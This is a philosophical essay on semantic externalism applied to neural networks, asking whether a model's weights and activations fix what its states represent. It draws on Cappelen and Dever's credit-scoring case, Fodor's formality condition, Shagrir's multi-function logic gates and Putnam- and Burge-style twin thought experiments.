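# External content in AI: why a model's internal states may not settle what it represents

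## What it means for a state inside a machine to be about something

Externalism about content is the view that what a thought, sentence or internal state is about depends partly on facts outside the person or machine that has it. The philosophers Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed the view in the 1970s for human language and thought, and more recently philosophers have begun to apply it to artificial neural networks. Engineers can record every number inside a network, but if externalists are right, even a complete record may not be enough to determine what any of those numbers represents. Internalists hold instead that a system's internal organisation fixes what its states are about, or at least fixes a kind of content good enough for explaining what the system does.

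A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers that stay fixed after training, and each one sets how strongly one unit's output affects another unit's input. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change with the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by their inner workings, search the activations for *features*, each of which they treat as one meaningful variable, such as "red" or "vertical edge". In early work on image classifiers, researchers looked for features in single units. Many now expect a feature to lie along a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of many units' values.

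In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a unit or a direction, and for something in the network's input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the inner item the *vehicle* and what it stands for the *content*. Vehicles act on one another to produce the network's output, and we use their content to make sense of that activity.

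In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) discusses a direction that researchers found inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It becomes active on text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. The vehicle is a list of thousands of numbers, and the content, if the researchers are right, is the actual bridge in San Francisco. They may not be exactly right, since other bridges can also activate it. Chalmers also warns that people in AI often call any pattern of internal activity a "representation". In the philosophical sense, a pattern represents only if it stands for something, as the numeral "2" stands for the number two.

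Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, compare a sock that Alan Turing once wore with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The sentence is about a tower and a city, while the sock isn't about anything. *Reference* is the relation between the name "Paris" and the city. The whole sentence also has a *truth condition*, which is how the world must be for the sentence to be true; in this case, the tower must be in the city. The name "Paris" has reference but no truth condition, because on its own it is neither true nor false.

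### Lucie's credit score

Cappelen and Dever build their book around an invented case. Lucie applies for a mortgage online and hands over her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts. Within minutes the bank turns her down, with no human involved in the decision. A neural network called SmartCredit has given her 550 on a scale from 1 to 1000, a score the bank regards as very poor.

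Lucie asks what the 550 means and what *makes* it mean that. She also wants to know which meaningful considerations led to it. These might include her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

The bank can say that the number is a credit score and represents how credit-worthy she is. Explaining what makes the number represent that would take a theory of content determination, also called "metasemantics". In Chalmers's example, it is a fact of semantics that "+" means addition, while the claim that it means addition because of how a community uses it would belong to metasemantics.

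The bank shows Lucie a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 units each and about 150,000 weighted connections between them (nine gaps between layers, with 128 × 128 connections in each, come to 147,456). Then it lets her watch the network process her own case. The input is a list of about 100,000 integers, which the network processes layer by layer to produce the output 550. Lucie points to a unit in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her credit. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself, and that only the network as a whole is informative. When she asks about income and late payments instead, the bank can show her where in the input her income appears, but it can say little about how the network assesses it.

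If Lucie followed every multiplication, she could fully explain why the network produced the numeral 550 and not, say, 610. Her explanation would describe only how numbers combine with one another and would never mention credit. The bank connects the arithmetic with credit by adding facts from outside it. One slot in the input holds the number of Lucie's Twitter followers. The designers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting the weights to bring its outputs closer to the scores that human assessors had given. The bank uses the output as a credit score. A trace of the arithmetic contains none of these facts, so it does not help answer Lucie's question about what makes the number mean what it does.

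That doesn't yet show that the meaning isn't in the network. Cappelen and Dever themselves describe a short Python program that tests whether a number is prime. Given 5009, it tries every integer from 2 to 5008, finds no divisor, and prints that 5009 is a prime number. They think this computation does explain why the output is about being prime, because being prime consists in having no such divisor. They concede in a footnote that this assumes a certain symbol in the code corresponds to division, and that a more complete explanation would have to account for that too. An internalist can reply that SmartCredit is like the prime tester, except that nobody has managed to interpret its computation.

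The bank's other remark, that different training data could have turned the same initial program into a detector of political affiliation, doesn't answer the internalist either, because different training would also have produced different weights. Lucie's case is a good argument that the trace is the wrong *explanation*, but showing that the internals don't settle content requires two systems with the same internals and different contents. Philosophers have tried to construct such pairs, most famously in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment.

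One can also reject the question. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI engineer, Alfred, who regards "SmartCredit says Lucie is high risk" as loose talk. In his view, the number is the output of a reliable tool, the bank does well to take it into account, and any meaning belongs to what people say afterwards. Cappelen and Dever admit they have not refuted him. Chalmers is more permissive and holds that even a thermostat plausibly represents things such as the current temperature, whether or not it has a mind. Anyone who sides with Alfred can still read the arguments about content as addressing where a machine's states would get their content if they had any.

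### The value of a banknote

Cappelen and Dever write that AI content is a problem "at the level of environmental and sociological detail", not one of programming. In their view, people look in the wrong place when they respond to an unreadable network by giving up on content, supposing that the network represents properties too complicated for any human to express, or building better tools to extract familiar contents from its computation.

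Cappelen and Dever compare content to the value of money. An investigator who puts dollar bills, krone coins and gold doubloons under a microscope won't find what makes them valuable in their atoms, their molecules, or the threads in the bills and ridges on the coins, because a banknote owes its value to the way people treat it. Cappelen and Dever call this search through the levels of an object "vertical". An explanation of value has to run "horizontally", at least in part, from the object to the people and practices around it, and they suggest that the same is true of content.

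The comparison shows that this kind of mistake is possible, but it is weaker as evidence that interpretability researchers are making it. The threads in a banknote do almost nothing when someone buys bread with it, whereas the activations in SmartCredit produce the 550. That gives us some reason to think a network's internals matter in a way that paper fibres don't. The doubloon is a mixed case, because people have to want gold but the coin also has to be gold, which is a fact about its atoms.

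The more careful passages of Cappelen and Dever's book support a mixed verdict. The externalism they describe there denies only that computation *alone* determines content, so internal states may help determine it. That seems right. If someone replaced SmartCredit's weights with random ones and left the bank and its habits alone, it would be a stretch to say that the outputs still represented anybody's credit-worthiness. Elsewhere, Cappelen and Dever make stronger claims. When discussing names, they call looking at internal computational structure "wrong-headed through and through", and near the end they claim that one can find content only by looking at external factors. These claims need more support than the modest version does.

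### Three claims in one

Part of the trouble is that "content lies outside the machine" can mean at least three things:

- *Determination*: the internal facts do not fix content. Two systems could match in every weight, every activation and every transition from state to state, and still differ in what their states are about.
- *Sensitivity*: the steps of a computation do not respond to content as such. What happens next depends on properties of the vehicle, such as how large a number is and where it sits, and what the vehicle stands for makes no further difference.
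- *Recovery*: inspecting the internals alone cannot reveal content.

Despite their names, all three claims are denials. Determination concerns what gives a state its content, Sensitivity concerns causes, and Recovery concerns what an investigator can know.

Determination needs a boundary between inside and outside, and people draw it in different places. Chalmers counts a network's history among the "computational facts" about it, along with its weights and activations. History is external on the definition above, since two networks could have the same weights and different pasts. So someone could agree with Chalmers that the computational facts, including history, largely fix content, and still accept Determination.

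Determination also doesn't have to be a necessary truth about content. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics (2024)* argues that the classic externalist arguments start from contingent facts about how people speak. Speakers judge that a name refers to the person at the origin of its chain of uses, and they defer to experts who correct them. An internalist theory would fit the language of a community that ignored the history of its names and declined to defer. If so, anyone arguing that Determination holds for a network has to consider the practices surrounding that network, and can't just assume that what is true of humans is true of it.

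Sensitivity does not by itself imply Determination. The prime tester's processor switches according to voltages, and would switch in the same way whatever the voltages stood for, so Sensitivity looks true of it. An internalist can grant this and still hold that the overall pattern of switching, with its thousands of failed divisions, makes the output about primes. Getting from Sensitivity to Determination requires the further premise that no pattern of content-blind steps is enough to fix content, which is more or less what the two sides disagree about.

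The reverse inference also requires assuming that each step depends only on the system's internal state at that moment. If so, two internal duplicates with different contents go through the same steps, so the difference in content does not affect the steps. That assumption seems to hold for a network computing on an isolated chip. It is less clear for an agent that looks things up partway through a task, because part of the process then runs outside what the duplicates share.

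Neither Sensitivity nor Recovery implies the other without a further assumption. A single step in SmartCredit operates on a few numbers, while an engineer can compare the activations for thousands of applicants and can know whose records the inputs were. Sensitivity would imply Recovery only if the engineer had no more information than the step receives. And if the engineer did fail, we could draw a conclusion about the steps only by assuming that any response to content leaves a trace an engineer can find.

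Determination and Recovery are the easiest to confuse, and the banknote example can be used against the people who introduced it to show the difference. A watermark doesn't make a note valuable, but a cashier who holds the note up to the light can tell what it is worth because she knows who prints such notes and what shops will accept. Training produces a network's weights much as the press produces the watermark. An investigator who knows roughly how people train networks might therefore work back from the weights to the training, and from the training to the content, even if the weights don't fix that content.

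The cashier relies on her background knowledge as well as the note. For an investigator with no such knowledge, Determination does imply Recovery, at least for those contents on which internal duplicates differ. But every actual investigator has some. To conclude that interpretability is seriously limited, we would also need the premise that a model's internals carry too little evidence of the relevant outside facts, even for someone who knows how the world usually works. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer could easily vary across networks and contents.

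Recovery could also be true while Determination is false. Chalmers mentions the possibility that some of a system's attitudes depend on whether a computation ever halts, which no algorithm can decide in every case. Facts about the computation would then fix the content, but an algorithmic inspector still couldn't always recover it. A network's size might also put its content beyond the reach of human inspectors, and the bank complained to Lucie only about size. Inferring Determination from a failure to read the network requires assuming that a good enough inspector could read off whatever the internals fix.

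Cappelen and Dever come close to a similar mistake at the end of their book. They note that people explained their own and each other's actions for millennia while knowing nothing about the structure of the brain, so explanation doesn't require knowledge of internal structure. They then call it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant. But knowledge can be useful without being necessary. Doctors diagnosed broken legs long before they had X-rays, and X-rays still help them do it.

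## What the steps of a computation respond to

When SmartCredit multiplies the number 13,483 by a weight, the multiplication goes the same way whether the number is about late card payments, French film or nothing at all. Sensitivity is the general claim that the steps of a computation do not respond to content as such. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this idea its best-known form in a 1980 essay, "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology". Fodor was writing about human minds, which he took to be computers of a sort. His *formality condition* is the principle that mental processes have access only to the formal, or non-semantic, properties of mental representations. Truth, reference and meaning are semantic properties, so on this principle they make no difference to how a mental process runs.

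### Fodor's formality condition

Fodor admits that he can't properly define "formal". It means roughly "syntactic", but rotating a mental image would also be a formal operation, and an image has no obvious syntax. He can only say that we can specify a formal operation without mentioning semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning, and nobody has a complete list of those properties. So he uses a metaphor, that formal operations apply to symbols according to their "shapes", which in a computer would be patterns of voltages.

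Even in this vague form, the formality condition excludes knowing and seeing from psychology. You can only know what is true and only see what is there, so both involve a relation to the world that formal processes have no access to. A psychology that keeps to the condition can still study belief.

Fodor derives a rule about research from this by picturing the mind as a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with sense organs that add new symbols from outside. What the machine does next depends on which symbols arrive, not on whether working eyes or a demon at a typewriter wrote them. So a psychologist who wants to explain the processing should classify mental states without asking whether they are true or what they refer to. Fodor calls this policy *methodological solipsism*, a phrase he takes from Putnam. Unlike an ordinary solipsist, who thinks nothing exists outside his own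 mind, a methodological solipsist believes in the outside world but leaves it out of his explanations.

Fodor's main illustration is a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that followed orders to rearrange blocks and answered questions about what it had done. The blocks didn't exist, but Winograd had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if they did. Fodor describes the result as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He also imagines a machine that answers baseball questions. If you ask it who had the most wins by a National League pitcher since Dizzy Dean, it prints that Robin Roberts won 28. Fodor denies that the machine has referred to Roberts. A programmer can read the output as a statement about him, but the computation would run the same way if nobody did.

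These two verdicts don't fit together very well. Fodor says that all the blocks program's beliefs are false, and a belief needs a truth condition to be false. But he also says that the baseball machine's symbols aren't about anything until somebody interprets them. The formality condition doesn't determine whether a machine has false beliefs or none, because it only concerns what the steps of a computation respond to.

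Fodor does think that his thoughts about Roberts are about Roberts, and he suggests that this is due to how he and Roberts are situated in the world. He also thinks that if researchers study only formal operations, they cannot explain how the symbols get their interpretation. But this doesn't follow, because steps that don't respond to content might still form a pattern that determines content, as the internalist said about the prime tester.

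Fodor doubts that it would be practical for another branch of psychology to study how thoughts connect with their objects. A law connecting thoughts about salt with salt would have to describe salt in terms used in scientific laws, such as "NaCl", and chemists have to supply those terms. Since people can think about anything, this branch of psychology would have to wait until all the other sciences were complete. That may be right if we insist on strict laws, but it seems too demanding as a general rule. Even though zoology is incomplete, an engineer can discover that a unit in an image classifier activates on pictures of dogs.

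The formality condition looks like a description of the hardware when applied to a digital computer, but it needs an argument when applied to minds. Fodor's main argument is about explaining behaviour. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. To predict what he will do, we have to know whether he thinks of her as "Jocasta" or as "my mother", although both expressions refer to the same woman. So his behaviour depends on the form of his representation, and its reference alone doesn't explain what he does.

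Fodor sketches a second argument, which we can illustrate with two instructions, "take an umbrella if it is raining" and "take an umbrella if you believe it is raining". They differ when you are wrong about the weather, but you would do the same things in trying to follow either. The argument is convincing about truth but much less so about meaning, because you can't follow either instruction without a belief that concerns rain and not, say, snow.

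In *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, Figdor (2008) points out a related gap. If internal processors respond only to syntax and not to any semantic property, then they don't respond to narrow content either, which is content that internally identical systems must share. So Sensitivity alone doesn't favour externalists over internalists.

### What "content is not computed" can mean

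People who say that a machine doesn't compute content may mean either Sensitivity or one part of Determination, that the steps of the computation don't fix content.

A third claim is that a system cannot calculate its own reference. If you ask a language model what its word "Paris" refers to, it might print "the capital of France" or a latitude and longitude. Whatever it prints is another representation, which needs a reference too.

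Fodor objects to a similar argument about truth, which holds that a mind can compare its representations with one another but never with the things they represent, so it has no access to whether they are true. He replies that the truth of a belief may consist in its matching the world even if we *find out* that it is true by comparing it with our other beliefs. The same reply works for reference. If the model's word "Paris" does refer to Paris, then "the capital of France" is a correct answer, and the model may give it reliably. But printing that answer can't make the word refer to Paris. For people and machines alike, a definition gives a word its reference only if the words in the definition already have theirs.

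It also helps to distinguish numerals from numbers. There is only one number seven, and it is abstract, so it can't move an electron. Many patterns stand for it, and each takes up space on a chip. Strictly speaking, then, SmartCredit's processor transforms numerals, and we say it multiplies numbers because we know what the numerals stand for.

In *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology* (1989), the philosopher Eric Dietrich uses an example from the programming language Lisp to argue that computers respond to meaning. To evaluate the expression (+ x 1), the machine has to look up what "x" stands for. Suppose it finds "6". Its next step then depends on what "x" denotes, so Dietrich concludes that the machine isn't manipulating symbols purely by their form.

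Dietrich adds that for the machine "x" means the expression "6", whereas for us it means the number six. This concession limits the argument a good deal. The look-up goes from one pattern in memory to another, and the machine can follow the reference only because the thing referred to is also a vehicle inside the machine. No such look-up leads from a slot in SmartCredit's input to Lucie's salary. Dietrich shows that "formal" and "semantic" aren't the clean opposites Fodor needed, but Sensitivity still holds for content about things beyond the machine's own symbols, which is the content Lucie was asking about.

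### One circuit, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. If a gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high, engineers would normally call it an AND gate, but that assumes high voltage counts as 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
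|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Function | | AND | OR |

The voltages are the same in both right-hand columns, and the electrons behave the same way whichever function the gate computes. The function still matters a great deal to the owner if the gate sits in an alarm that should ring only when two sensors agree.

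Both readings treat all high voltages alike and all low voltages alike, and differ only in the labels they give them. One might therefore object that this is only a trick with labels. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), the philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a device that avoids this objection. It has three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). It outputs high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium in every other case. We can turn it into a two-valued gate by grouping medium with either low or high. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case.

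| Input voltages | Output voltage | Medium grouped with low (0); high is 1 | Medium grouped with high (1); low is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
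| Function | | AND | OR |

The two readings here differ in which physical states count as the *same* state. The labels aren't swapped, since high counts as 1 and low as 0 on both readings.

Shagrir extends the example to larger systems. An AND gate and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, together add two binary digits. Given 1 and 1, they produce 10, which is binary for two. If you build the adder from suitable three-range gates, the same hardware is also a pair of OR gates under the other grouping, which would turn 1 and 1 into 11. Shagrir argues that, for an automaton of any size, one could build a physical system that simultaneously implements it and a different automaton with as many gates. He doesn't claim that ordinary computers are like this, or that every object implements every program. Most machines may have only one natural description at a given level of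 complexity. But the construction seems physically possible, and it shows that a complete record of a device's voltages can fail to determine which logical function it computes.

### How a rule about shapes can preserve truth

Logic explains how computers can draw sensible conclusions without relying on luck, even if the steps of a computation don't respond to content. Imagine a machine that stores sentences as strings of characters and follows one rule, which lets it copy either of two sentences joined by "&" onto a new line. From "Lucie is in debt & Lucie has a job" it can produce "Lucie is in debt". To do this, it only has to locate the "&" and copy the characters next to it. The rule never leads from a true sentence to a false one if "&" means "and", though it sometimes would if "&" meant "or". Figdor describes this as the canonical computational explanation of truth-preserving thought,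 in which the syntax mirrors the semantics.

Logicians call a rule *sound* if the conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes the premises true. An interpretation here assigns meanings to the names and predicates but always reads "&" as "and". The copying rule is sound because if "A & B" is true, then A and B are both true, by the meaning of "and", so whichever one the machine copies is true. This proof doesn't depend on who Lucie is, and it works equally well if "Lucie" names a racehorse and "is in debt" means "is made of tin". Because the proof holds under all these interpretations, it can't establish which one is right for the machine.

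Suppose the machine also has a rule that lets it join any two sentences it has on record with "&". If both rules preserve truth, "A & B" must be true exactly when A and B are both true. An internalist could then claim to have derived the truth condition of "&" from the rules alone.

But this assumes that the rules preserve truth. If we swap true and false throughout, as with the gate, "&" behaves like "or", and the same rules preserve *falsity*. Somebody or something has to settle which state counts as true before we can use soundness to learn anything about "&".

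SmartCredit has no soundness proof, and any accuracy it has comes from training on human assessors' scores. The training procedure only compared the network's output numerals with the assessors' numerals and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. The assessors knew what credit was, but their understanding affected the weights only by affecting which numerals they wrote down. Sensitivity therefore seems to hold for training as well as for the finished network.

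### The prime tester and its footnote

The prime tester is the hardest case for the view that computation does not settle content, because its content seems to come from its code. But this assumes that a certain symbol in the code corresponds to division, as Cappelen and Dever concede in their footnote.

To see how much depends on that assumption, we can run the program on a very small machine that stores numbers as four binary digits, with high voltage counting as 1. To test the number 5, the machine stores 0101. It divides 5 by 2, 3 and 4, gets remainders 1, 2 and 1, and outputs "prime" because no remainder is 0.

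Now suppose low voltage counts as 1, while every voltage in the machine stays the same. This flips all four digits, which turns any number *n* into 15 − *n*, so the stored pattern is now 1010, or 10. The trial divisors are 13, 12 and 11, and the results of the three operations are 14, 13 and 14, which aren't remainders of anything obvious. The final report would be false if it still meant "this number is prime", since 10 is not prime, but true if it meant "15 minus this number is prime".

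Given that the symbol means division and the patterns stand for numbers in the usual way, the code explains very well why the report that 5009 is prime is *correct*. It doesn't explain why the symbol means division or why the printed word "prime" means prime. If someone changed the last line of the program to print "5009 is a green number", the machine would carry out the same divisions as before.

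An internalist can reply that the flipped reading is contrived, since its basic operation takes two numbers, subtracts each from 15, finds a remainder, and subtracts that remainder from 15. Perhaps the right interpretation of a system is the simplest one that fits its whole organisation, in which case the prime tester is about primes. This is a serious proposal, but it relies on a principle for choosing among interpretations as well as on the facts about which step follows which.

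### Whether content helps to define the computation

Some philosophers object to separating a computation from its content, as we have done so far. They argue that we can't say *which* computation a system performs until we know something about its content. Shagrir defends this view but also accepts Sensitivity. He distinguishes what makes a process run as it does from what makes it count as a process of a certain type. The voltages in his device don't respond to content, but whether the device counts as an AND gate might still depend on content.

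Dietrich argues for a version of this view with the example of an unfamiliar calculator. If you type "2 + 2", it only repeats the last 2. If you type "2 2 +", it shows 4, and "1 2 + 3 + 4 +" gives 10. You conclude that it stores numbers in a stack, removes the top two when it receives an operation, and puts the result back on top. This explanation depends on treating some of the machine's states as standing for numbers. Without that assumption, you could just as well have decided that the device's purpose is to map "2 + 2" to nothing. Dietrich quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who held that abacuses and calculators, unlike steam plants and food processors, are best explained in terms of what their signs stand for.

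Dietrich's view isn't externalist, though. He imagines an exact duplicate of himself who never had any causal connection with Dietrich's great-grandmother. Dietrich says their states must have the same content because they compute the same function, so the duplicate has thoughts about her too. An externalist would reject this. One can therefore hold that content defines computation and still deny that content depends on history.

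Smith's point about explanation may also be weaker than it looks. We need an interpretation to *understand* a calculator, but this doesn't show that the calculator's computation depends on one. Dietrich argues separately that it does, but that argument, about looking up "x", only relates one symbol to another.

Shagrir has a stronger argument, based on devices like the one with three voltage ranges. A system can implement several automata at once, and we count different ones as its computation in different settings. Something must determine which one counts, and the voltages can't, because they are the same for all of them. Shagrir says that content does. Suppose the device is a sensor whose low and medium outputs stand for apples and whose high output stands for oranges. Then the right grouping puts medium with low, and the sensor computes AND. If we move it to surroundings in which medium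 also stands for oranges, it computes OR.

For Shagrir, a change of content changes the computation only if it changes which outputs share a content. If the low and medium outputs both came to stand for green and the high output for red, the sensor would still compute AND. This is part of his answer to the philosopher Frances Egan, who objected that if computational theories depended on the environment, we would lose generalisations that hold across environments. Shagrir agrees that we should keep those generalisations and says that his view preserves them, except where a new environment changes how the outputs are grouped.

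As Shagrir reports, the philosophers Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo choose neither AND nor OR. They think the device's computation is the whole three-valued pattern, which needs no content to define it. Shagrir replies that we would then have to deny that a two-range sensor and a three-range sensor ever perform the same computation, even if both do their job by computing AND. Any finer distinction among voltages would create another type of computation, until perhaps no two physical devices computed the same thing. Dewhurst concedes that this is a serious problem. It seems less serious to me than it does to Shagrir, because people routinely classify machines more or less finely for different purposes, but it does give us reason to doubt that each device has one basic computation.

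The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts more of the argument. He agrees that something outside the device settles which automaton counts, but he thinks it could be the effects of the device's outputs instead of content. If a high output moves a robot arm and the other outputs don't, then medium belongs with low, and the device computes AND. We can say all this without mentioning what any state is about. Shagrir replies that the arm may have the same problem as the gate. If medium outputs produce a medium-sized movement, we again have to choose a grouping, by deciding whether that movement counts as moving. He also describes a case in which content groups medium with high while the arm groups it with low. To explain how the device sorts fruit, he says, we would use the OR description and ignore the arm.

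The fruit case is persuasive about explanation, but the reply about the arm seems to count against Shagrir too. Content can settle the choice between AND and OR only if something has already settled the content, and Shagrir takes it as given that the medium output stands for oranges. An account of why it does would presumably mention causes, uses or purposes. Like arm movements, these come in degrees and can be grouped in different ways.

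Piccinini has a related worry that theories explaining content partly in terms of computation would become circular if content helped define computation. Shagrir accepts that such theories would then need a separate account of the content they presuppose. Neither philosopher has shown that the other relies on the wrong external facts, and both hold that facts outside the device partly determine what it computes.

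Egan, by contrast, keeps the environment out altogether. Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, quotes her claim that "if two systems are molecular duplicates then they are computational duplicates". Her reason is that a computational theory assigns symbols to a system's physical features and then describes formal operations on those symbols, and nothing in this refers to the surroundings. (She has a separate view of content, as a gloss that theorists add to the computational theory, while the philosopher Stephen Stich wanted psychology to drop content altogether.)

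Wilson replies that Egan's conclusion follows only if the computational system ends where the individual does. When people multiply large numbers, they write intermediate results on paper and read them back. We can at least coherently describe the person and the paper as one system performing one computation. In that case, a molecular duplicate of the person without the paper would lack part of the computation.

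An AI agent that saves its notes to a file would be a similar case. But Wilson's argument only extends the boundary of the computation into the environment. The symbols on the paper take part in the computation because of their shapes and the rules for using them, and Wilson describes the computational level without referring to what they represent. He shows that the environment can be part of a computation, which is different from Shagrir's claim that content helps to define one.

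Figdor questions whether the physical structure that processors respond to is intrinsic, as most of the others assume. A structure is intrinsic if a thing could have it whatever its surroundings were like. She points to a dispute in chemistry over whether a completely isolated molecule would have its familiar structure, and to neuroscientists who identify brain areas partly by what they are for. If some structure depends on the surroundings, wide content might depend on that structure, and so wide content could have effects after all. Figdor claims only that this is compatible with the computational picture, and that limited claim seems right.

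Her examples don't make it likely for a neural network, though. Scientists classify a brain area by its function, but this doesn't show that neighbouring neurons respond to the classification. And even if a molecule needs an electromagnetic field around it to have a shape, the field isn't what the molecule represents. A case that threatens Sensitivity would need a step that depends on the fact that gives a state its content. It is hard to see how a chip that adds two stored numerals could have such a dependence.

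The dispute over how to define computation affects how to test Determination. On Shagrir's view, two copies of his sensor could perform different computations in different surroundings even if their voltages matched at every moment. So anyone looking for a pair of identical machines with different contents shouldn't require the machines to "perform the same computation", because on a semantic account that could exclude some such pairs. Requiring their physical states and transitions to match is enough, and both sides can check this without agreeing on what a computation is.

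## Identical machines in different environments

The standard argument for Determination comes from two thought experiments about people. Hilary Putnam described two men who match internally but use the word "water" for different liquids. Tyler Burge described a man whose belief about his own leg would have had different content if other people had used a word differently. Both arguments also apply to neural networks, which, unlike people, can be duplicated exactly by copying a file.

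### Water and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth except for one liquid. The liquid in its lakes and taps tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. The people there speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". Putnam sets the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, a typical speaker on Earth, may have exactly the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue as his counterpart on Twin Earth. Yet Putnam judges that Oscar's word applies only to H₂O, and his counterpart's only to XYZ.

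Putnam argues that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers around him call "water". Which samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take decades to answer. A man in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken by his own standard. This is Putnam's reply to the objection that the word applied to both liquids in 1750 and that chemists later narrowed its meaning.

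The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that human bodies consist mostly of water, so Oscar's counterpart can't be his exact duplicate. Putnam's other examples don't have this problem. In one, people on Twin Earth make their pans from molybdenum and call it "aluminum". Neither Oscar nor his counterpart could tell the two metals apart, though a metallurgist on either planet could. Putnam also admits that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, and he thinks a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him would mean beeches by "elm" in a place where people had swapped the two words.

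Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, keeps the person fixed and changes only how other people talk. A man who has had arthritis for years, and knows a good deal about it, tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the man living through exactly the same physical events, and hearing the same words, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments. In that community, Burge argues, the man doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, because he had no way to acquire the notion of arthritis. He believes something else, which may well be true. Burge adds that we could suppose the man dropped dead as soon as he had spoken, so the doctor's correction can't explain the difference.

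The two cases support the same argument:

1. Two systems could match in every internal state and transition while their surroundings differ.
2. In such a pair, matching words or states could refer to different things.
3. States that refer to different things differ in content.
4. So a system's internal states and transitions do not fix its content.

Philosophers often express the conclusion by saying that content doesn't *supervene* on what is inside the system. Egan explains in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that, roughly, A supervenes on B if there can be no difference in A without a difference in B.

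Someone could accept that Oscar and his counterpart refer to different liquids and still deny that their words differ in meaning. Lecture notes from the University of Vermont distinguish the weaker conclusion that a speaker's psychological state doesn't determine what his words apply to from the stronger one that it doesn't determine what they mean. To reach the stronger conclusion, Putnam must assume that meaning determines what a word applies to. If content is what a state is about, this assumption is trivially true, but defenders of narrow content think there is another kind of content for which it is false.

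Burge disagrees with Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". According to a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his arguments show that the slogan is misleading, because the twins' thoughts themselves differ. Meanings are in the head, but which meanings they are depends partly on what is outside it. Similarly, a state that represents something could be entirely inside a network even if what it represents depends on the network's surroundings.

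### One network, two novelists

Imagine two communities, which we will call East and West, that have never been in contact. Every book, letter and web page in East has a match in West, character for character. Many of these texts mention a novelist called Odile Marsh, but the name traces back to a different real woman in each community. East's Marsh grew up in a lighthouse. West's Marsh grew up on a farm but told her first interviewer that she grew up in a lighthouse, and everyone has repeated the lie since.

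An engineer in each community now trains a language model. Both engineers use the same code, the same starting weights, the same texts in the same order, and hardware that rounds numbers in the same way, so the trained networks are identical to the last bit. Given the same prompt, both networks compute the same activations and print "Odile Marsh grew up in a lighthouse", a sentence that is true in East and false in West.

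East and West are parts of the same world, so if both sentences expressed the same claim about the same woman, they would both be true or both be false. If one is true and the other false, they must be about different women. This inference would fail if East and West were different possible worlds, since a single claim can be true in one and false in another.

The network's "Odile Marsh" might still not refer to anybody, but Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that it could. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that looked like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the tracks would mean nothing. But if a student, Luke, has read only this one sentence about Peano and repeats it in a text message, he has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the result. Everything substantial that Luke believes about "Peano" fits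 Gödel better, so his beliefs can't connect the name with Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model also learns from text with this kind of history, which may be enough for its names to refer even if the model has no access to that history.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise argues that text isn't a set of empty marks, since books and conversations pass reference along among people who have never encountered the things they discuss. But it also asks whether the process that produces a model's output has any referential organisation of its own. Such organisation might be necessary for reference, but it can't explain why the two networks refer to different women, because both would have it.

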